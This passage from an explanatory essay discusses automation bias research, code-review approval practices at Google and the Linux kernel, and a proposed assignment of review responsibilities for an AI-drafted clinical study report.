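Experiments from the 1990s suggest that accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people have to answer for. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a computer task that resembled flying, in which they kept a moving target in view and watched gauges. Some students had an automated aid that announced most events correctly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a study of 80 students, those with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for those without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

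In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it they had to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Having to justify their speed or their performance on the tracking task did not have this benefit. By analogy, a company that holds its reviewers accountable for how many reports they finish probably won't get them to catch more errors.

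In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference, perhaps because airline pilots are already used to answering for their decisions. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

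Most of the pilots who shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false fire message later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Similarly, a reviewer asked months later to explain a missed error may sincerely remember checking a source they never opened. Notes made during the review are therefore much better evidence than an interview after something has gone wrong.

Adding a second person did not help in these experiments. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared students working alone with students in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that an automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unannounced events. A follow-up with professional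 aircrews, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), found that the bias persisted in crews, and that neither training nor reminders on the display made a difference.

These experiments involved short tasks on old equipment, so the percentages are weak evidence about document review. Both members of a pair also watched the same display. Two reviewers who read the same AI draft are in a similar position, but a company can give one of them the source tables before the draft. It can also hold them responsible for different things, so that neither can assume the other has done the job.

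Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed a wider range of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people think more carefully about a decision if they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they made it, to an audience whose opinion they do not know. People who learn this only afterwards tend to defend the decision they have already made. A reviewer should therefore know at the start that somebody may ask how they checked a claim, and should not know which answer the project leader wants.

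### Who approves AI-written code?

Software companies have long recorded approvals, and their practices now apply to a lot of AI output. *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), by Titus Winters, Tom Manshreck and Hyrum Wright, describes three approvals for a change to Google's code. Another engineer confirms that the change makes sense and does what its author intends. An owner of that part of the code agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that it follows the company's style. One reviewer can give all three approvals, and an author who is an owner or holds the language qualification does not need a colleague for the corresponding approval. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it.

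Each approver answers a different question, a division that Mason and Malaty lacked in *Jordan*. A drug company could similarly ask one person whether the numbers match the tables, another whether the conclusions follow, and a third whether the report is in the regulator's format. The approval screen should show which question each person answered instead of three identical ticks.

*Harness engineering* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI project in which AI agents wrote all of a product's code. People could review the agents' changes but did not have to, and the team had handed almost all review to other agents. The engineers concentrated on the instructions, tests and tools that the agents used. This arrangement is close to the overall accountability that the financial officials emphasised.

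This model suits some code better than it suits a formal submission. A software team can run automated tests, release a change to a few users and undo it if something breaks. A drug company cannot test its report on a small group of regulators first, and withdrawing a false statement does not undo a decision that relied on it.

The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, holds human contributors fully responsible for the AI-generated code they submit. Its guidance on coding assistants requires them to review the code and add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI agents may not add this line. The record can also name the AI tool that helped, so later reviewers can see both the tool and the person responsible.

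### An assignment for one clinical study report

Suppose a drug company uses AI to draft a clinical study report with 500 claims, 100 of which concern the drug's main effects and safety. The company could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The medical writer, as the user | Giving the AI tool the right sources, and listing which sections it wrote and which claims nobody has checked |
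| Verify facts | A second writer who did not work on the draft | Opening the source for every claim, and checking the report against a list of required contents |
| Verify conclusions | The trial's statistician and a physician | Whether the data support each main conclusion |
| Approve | The responsible medical officer | Reading the main results and the verifiers' notes, and signing only the final version |
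| Keep the record | A document controller | Saving the AI draft, the approved version, the notes and the names and dates |
| Provide time and staff | The head of regulatory affairs | A schedule that allows the checks, and regular tests of how many errors reviewers catch |

The schedule should be based on the amount of checking needed, not the time left before the deadline. If the second writer needs 10 minutes for each important claim and 2 minutes for each of the others, the factual check takes about 30 hours, or five working days at six hours of careful checking a day. If the project plan allows only two days, the head of regulatory affairs has to move the deadline or add reviewers. Telling the second writer to "prioritise" would still leave too little time and would make that person responsible for the shortage.

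Either verifier or the document controller can stop the submission. A verifier might do so because a conclusion has no support, and the controller because the text has changed since approval. The person who placed the hold lifts it when the problem is solved. If people disagree about a hold, the head of regulatory affairs may overrule it, but must sign a written explanation. The medical officer can refuse to sign the submission but cannot remove someone else's hold, since the officer may be under the most pressure to finish.

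The record does not have to be long. In her July order in *Leiske*, more than five months after the filing, Will asked who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the checkers had used and whether their corrections had reached the final brief. The saved files should let the document controller answer equivalent questions about the report, even if the writer has left the company.

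It helps to test the assignment of responsibility on a few hypothetical failures in advance. If the second writer opened the right table but misread a number, the company corrects the report with the regulator and uses the mistake in training. If the handover list described an AI-written section as human work, the medical writer answers for that. If the second writer asked for five days, received two and recorded the objection, the head of regulatory affairs answers for the errors in the unchecked pages.
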